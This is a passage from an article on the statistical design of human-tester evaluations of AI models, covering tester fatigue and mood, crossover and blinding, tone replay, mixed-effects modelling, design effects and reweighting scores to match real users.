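| 3. Hide which model is which | In use, but often impossible when the comparison is with no AI |
| 4. Limit session length and randomise item order | In use; no established best length |
| 5. Record mood and fatigue before the first message | Proposal |
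| 6. Replay saved messages in several tones | Tested with exam questions; a proposal for testers' own messages |
| 7. Analyse the results with terms for tester, item and session | Tested for items; a proposal for testers and sessions |
| 8. Reweight the results to match real users | Standard in opinion polls; a proposal here |

### Best, typical or worst performance

The state testers should be in depends on whether a score is meant to measure the best results anyone can get from a model, the results typical users get, or the worst the model might do. Rested, practised testers with several tries at each task will come closest to the best results. Estimating typical results requires testers who resemble typical users, including some who are tired after a long shift. In a worst-case test of what a determined attacker could do, a bored red-teamer is a flaw. If the concern is a chatbot giving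 bad medical advice, the worst case may involve a frightened user.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* expects the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter even when the average is harmless. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for people in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, contrasting the most that a determined bad actor could gain from a model with the average improvement for ordinary users. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down the target of a red-teaming test as a threat model. For human testers, the threat model should include their hours, breaks and pay.

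An evaluation also estimates users' performance at a particular time. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human-uplift studies. One complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A decision about releasing a model may depend on that future performance, and estimating it calls for testers with more practice than today's average user.

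### Every tester uses every model

If the same people test both models, a gifted or grumpy tester affects both scores. Half the testers should start with model A and half with model B, so that tiredness in the second session also affects both models equally. The tasks should rotate too, because nobody can come fresh to a task they have already solved. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), which compared tools for explaining possible security flaws in code, used four groups. The same arrangement for two models would look like this.

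| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A, task set 1 | Model B, task set 2 |
| 2 | Model A, task set 2 | Model B, task set 1 |
| 3 | Model B, task set 1 | Model A, task set 2 |
| 4 | Model B, task set 2 | Model A, task set 1 |

The researchers estimated that giving each tool to a separate group would have required roughly twice as many people for the same statistical power.

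The drawback is carry-over from the first model to the second. A red-teamer who finds a trick that works on A will try it on B, and a tester annoyed by B may start on A in a bad mood. Balanced order cancels carry-over only when it is equally strong in both directions. If only B annoys people, going second lowers A's scores but not B's. Putting the sessions on different days should help. An analyst can also compare only the first sessions, but this discards half the data and leaves each model tested by different people.

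Small studies can do little to rule out carry-over. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of software for supervising several AI coding agents, compared 16 people's first and second sessions on five measures. No difference was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.29 standard deviations. But with 16 people, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true difference could easily be half a standard deviation.

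Testers also shouldn't know which model they are using, since a famous name may make them more patient or more suspicious. This is fairly easy to hide if both models have the same plain interface, though speed can reveal which is which. In the study of security flaws, the researchers generated the explanations in advance so that nobody had to wait. This made the timings fairer, but it also hides a real fault if slow replies are one reason people lose patience with a model.

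Participants in a human-uplift trial know whether they have AI, but the graders usually don't need to know who had which tool. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, removed system names from the reports and showed the reports to raters in random order.

### Shorter sessions and a question about mood

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes several ways to limit fatigue. The researchers had each participant review software repairs in four rounds, chose security flaws confined to a single file, and explained the task in a video beforehand. Participants who passed the attention checks took 68 minutes on average. But everyone saw the four flaws in the same order, so a change in later rounds could come from learning, tiredness or the flaws themselves. Randomizing the order for each participant would have helped separate these causes.

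A pilot can reveal that sessions are too long. In *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026), a study of reading on screens, several pilot participants with low vision suddenly became too tired to continue, so many people would have completed only one of the two conditions. The researchers moved two trials of each condition to the start, with a workload questionnaire after each, and then alternated the conditions. Participants stopped when they finished, felt too tired or reached 30 minutes. An evaluation of two models could do the same, so that even people who leave early have tried both, but frequent switching increases the risk of carry-over between models.

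*Sidekick* (2026) included a direct check for fatigue. Participants completed eight sessions of eight minutes each, working without AI in the first and last and alongside AI agents in the other six. Comparing the first and last sessions measures the combined effect of practice and fatigue, which can cancel each other out. A comparison of models could include a similar check by having testers begin and end with a few tasks on the same reference model.

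Before the first message of each session, testers can use three short scales to rate how pleasant their mood is, how aroused they feel and how tired they are, which takes less than a minute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends collecting baseline data, including motivation and confidence, before assigning people to groups. Ratings after the session are worth collecting too, but as a result of the test, because they show how the model left testers feeling. Nobody seems to have established whether a few ratings beforehand predict a model's scores.

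### Replaying the testers' messages

Mood ratings may show that irritable testers got worse results, but not whether wording was the reason. To test wording alone, the team takes a sample of testers' opening messages and prepares a calm version, a frustrated version and a neutral one of equal length for each, as in the three-message comparison. Two people who don't know the purpose list the facts and requests in each version, and the team rewrites or discards any version whose list differs. Every model then answers every version several times, and the graders see only the replies and the original task.

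A non-significant result does not show that tone makes no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for safety studies that find no effect. In these tests, researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. If the limit is half a percentage point, the comparison of praise with threats by Joshi and colleagues passes, but their comparison of emotional with neutral prompts does not.

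Replay works less well for later messages, because they respond to what the first model wrote. A message such as "No, the other booking" may make no sense to a model that has mentioned only one. The team can give every model the same saved conversation up to that point and grade only the next reply, but this leaves out what a frustrated person would have done after reading that reply.

### The mixed-effects model, term by term

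After the sessions, the team has to separate the difference between the models from the effects of tone, person, task and day. A mixed-effects model estimates them together:

logit P(success) = a + b·model + c·tone + d·(model × tone) + tester + item + session.

The left side is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39, and a 50% chance has a logit of zero. Using logits keeps every predicted probability between 0% and 100%. On the right, "model" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and "tone" is 0 for a calm message and 1 for a frustrated one.

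Suppose that on a typical task, a typical tester succeeds with A 80% of the time using calm messages and 60% using frustrated ones. With B, the figures are 75% and 70%.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Success with A and a calm message | 1.39 |
| b | B's lead over A with calm messages | −0.29 |
| c | Effect of frustration on A | −0.98 |
| d | Effect of frustration on B minus its effect on A | 0.73 |
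| tester | How far this person is above or below the typical tester | Varies by person |
| item | How much easier or harder this task is than the typical one | Varies by task |
| session | How far this person is above or below their usual level on this occasion | Varies by session |

The prediction for B with a frustrated message is 1.39 − 0.29 − 0.98 + 0.73 = 0.85, which corresponds to 70%.

The ranking depends on d. B's lead is b = −0.29 with calm messages, so A wins, and b + d = 0.44 with frustrated ones, so B wins. An analyst who leaves out d gets a single figure between the two, which depends on how many of the panel's messages were frustrated. If d were zero, frustration could still change the gap in percentage points, but not the order. Halving the odds for both models, for example, would lower a 90% success rate to 82% and a 50% rate to 33%.

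Estimating d takes much more data than estimating which model is better on average. The average lead uses all the attempts, but d is the difference between two leads that each use only half of them, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting a d as large as the average lead therefore takes about four times the sample, which is the figure *Principles and Guidelines* gives. Detecting a d half that size would take about 16 times the sample.

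For the last three terms, the calculation estimates how widely testers, items and sessions vary. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied models of this kind to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gave more precise estimates than simple averages, though it relies on more assumptions. The report covers differences between questions, not testers.

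NIST's *New Report*, which announced that work, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of logical arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. With added terms for tester and session, the same method could distinguish testers who are always weak from testers who have bad days.

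The formula assumes that a given tester raises or lowers both models' scores equally. If some testers raise A's scores more and others raise B's more, the analyst should add a tester × model term. Without it, the margin of error for b will be too narrow.

### Leaving in the frustration that a model causes

Including the tone term is safe when the researchers choose the tone, as in a replay. In a live session, the model may have provoked the tester's tone. Frustration is then a mediator, and including tone in the formula would make b leave out the failures that a model causes by annoying its testers.

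To estimate the full difference between two models, the analyst should adjust for the mood that testers reported before the session instead of the tone of their live messages. Tennenholtz and colleagues apply the same rule to simulated users, who should begin with a mood and a way of reacting. A tester's mood at the start of a second session may include annoyance at the first model, but the analyst can still adjust for it because the second model didn't cause it.

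### What 1,000 attempts are worth

Suppose 20 testers each make 50 attempts with a model. The total is 1,000, but attempts by one person resemble each other because they share that person's skill, habits and mood. If the correlation between two attempts by the same tester is 0.1, the formula for repeated runs of one question gives the factor by which the variance grows, called the design effect:

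1 + (attempts per tester − 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

The 1,000 attempts therefore carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. For a success rate of 70%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, instead of the 1.4 it would be if all 1,000 attempts were independent.

| Testers | Attempts each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 |
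| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |

Making the same 20 people work twice as long adds almost no information and would probably make them more tired. Their attempts could never provide more information than 200 independent ones, however long they worked.

Having every tester use both models removes much of this problem from the comparison. Suppose 1,000 attempts are split equally between models A and B, which each succeed about 70% of the time. If ten testers use A and ten others use B, the measured difference in success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If all 20 testers make 25 attempts with each model, the standard error is about 2.7 points, provided that differences between testers affect both models equally. Matching that precision with separate groups would take about 130 testers making 50 attempts each.

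The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, and researchers running a real evaluation should estimate it from their own data. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting it when data come in clusters. Calculating it requires an anonymous code that links each person's attempts. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluations by raters typically lack such codes.

### Matching the mix of real users

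The last step adjusts the score to the people who will use the model. Suppose testers made 1,000 attempts with each model, starting 900 of them calm and 100 frustrated. The success rates are the same as in the earlier example, with starting mood in place of tone. Half of the intended users are frustrated when they start, according to a survey.

| | Test panel, 10% frustrated | Intended users, 50% frustrated |
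|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% |
| Model B | 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 70% = 74.5% | 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 70% = 72.5% |

A wins on the panel, while B should do better with the intended users. The order changes when a third of users are frustrated.

The reweighted scores are less precise because half of each now depends on 100 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error of A's score would rise from 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the gap between the models would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. B's lead of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. It would be better to schedule more sessions when testers are likely to be tired or annoyed, such as at the end of the working day.

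The survey should ask users the same questions that testers answered, since the tone of saved messages doesn't reliably show how their writers felt. Reweighting also assumes that frustrated testers behave like frustrated users, but a tester irritated by a late train may be more patient with a chatbot than a user whose refund has gone missing.

### What current guidance asks about testers

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly covers who the testers are and how they worked, with little on how they felt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has two criteria for human baselines, the scores of people who take the same test as the model. These criteria cover the number of people, their qualifications and recruitment, their results, and any differences between their test and the model's, but not how tired they were. *Principles and Guidelines* comes closer to addressing the tester's state. It asks researchers to log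 working and idle time, report which people knew who had AI, watch for changes in graders' standards, and check whether the order of tasks affected the results. However, none of its 33 guidelines mentions mood or fatigue, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

NIST has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. They begin with defining the evaluation's purpose, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

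Many evaluations don't report basic facts about their testers. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one gave the participants' time limit. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that recent computational linguistics papers often left out important details of their human evaluations, even though the check gave credit for any information at all. It offers 20 criteria as a minimum template. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently. Reports could add session length, number of attempts, item order and testers' starting mood in a few lines.

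Experts also disagree about which mistakes to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends p-values below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false findings could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous effect, so they accept the usual 0.05 but ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If the first rule is combined with the usual 80% chance of detection, both rules require a little over 160 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between separate groups. The usual 0.05 threshold and 80% chance would require about 100.

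*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After a trial of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power, since regulators don't currently need one yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions help explain why people give up or leave facts out. But someone choosing between two models does have to make one decision, and a description of a few people can't show which model is better on average.

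### Are the controls worth it?

Cost is a serious objection. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier uplift studies on biological risks, several with 8, 10, 57 or 100 participants. The studies discussed by Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110. Few of these studies could be used to estimate how mood changes the difference between two models. But rotating models, randomising items and hiding names add little expense, and they protect the comparison even if the team never measures mood. Estimating d is expensive, but replay makes it cheaper because software can send the same messages thousands of times. The team can also replay the messages to later models, whereas repeating a human trial means recruiting again.

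Some evaluations don't need controls for mood at all. On self-contained factual questions, Joshi and colleagues found that tone made little difference to frontier models on average. Running the calculation for the two coding assistants backwards shows whether mood could explain a lead:

effect needed = lead ÷ difference in the share of frustrated testers.

Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points, and 60% of B's testers were frustrated but only 10% of A's, a difference of 0.5. Frustration would have to lower success by 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 points to account for the whole lead. A drop that large is implausible for exam questions but not for AI agents, which lost more than 20 points in some experiments with impatient customers.

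Staff may not want their employer to keep a record of their moods. A manager could use it to judge who copes badly with pressure, and people who suspect this will report that they feel fine, which makes the data unreliable. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for informed consent to the logging of interactions, with separate choices for different uses of the data. A team can make the mood questions optional, store the answers under a code and keep them from managers. But in a team of five, a code and a timestamp may be enough to identify someone. Such a team may do better to leave out the questions and rely on random assignment and rotation.

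Deliberately upsetting testers would be harder to defend. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats NIST's requirement that evaluations with human subjects meet the rules for protecting them. Researchers can use replay and simulated users to study angry messages without upsetting testers. They can also compare people's ordinary good and bad days, or give a random half of the testers an extra break. These methods probably can't reproduce severe distress, so some uncertainty will remain about how models treat people in a crisis.

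Controls can also make a test less like real life. Rested testers in short sessions, with no brand names and equal waiting times, may do better than people do at work. Paskov and colleagues note that short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to identify causes but may not reflect real use. A team can use the controlled test to compare the models, then watch a smaller group use them for their own work. If that group loses patience much more often than the testers did, the team needs to reweight the controlled scores or change the test conditions.

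Which controls are worth the effort depends mainly on what people do in the test.

| Kind of evaluation | Controls to use first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, automatic marking | Several wordings of each question; an item term | Treating repeated runs as new questions |
| AI agent with simulated users | The same simulator for every agent; a check that the necessary facts reached the agent | Deciding in advance that the user ends up frustrated |
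| Red-teaming | Rotated models; equal time and limits on attempts; judges who don't know the model | Tired testers, if the target is the worst case |
| Human-uplift trial | Mood recorded before assignment; everyone kept in the analysis; graders who don't know the group | Adjusting for frustration that arose during the trial |
| Rating panel | Every model in every session; random order; hidden repeats | Long sessions devoted to one model |
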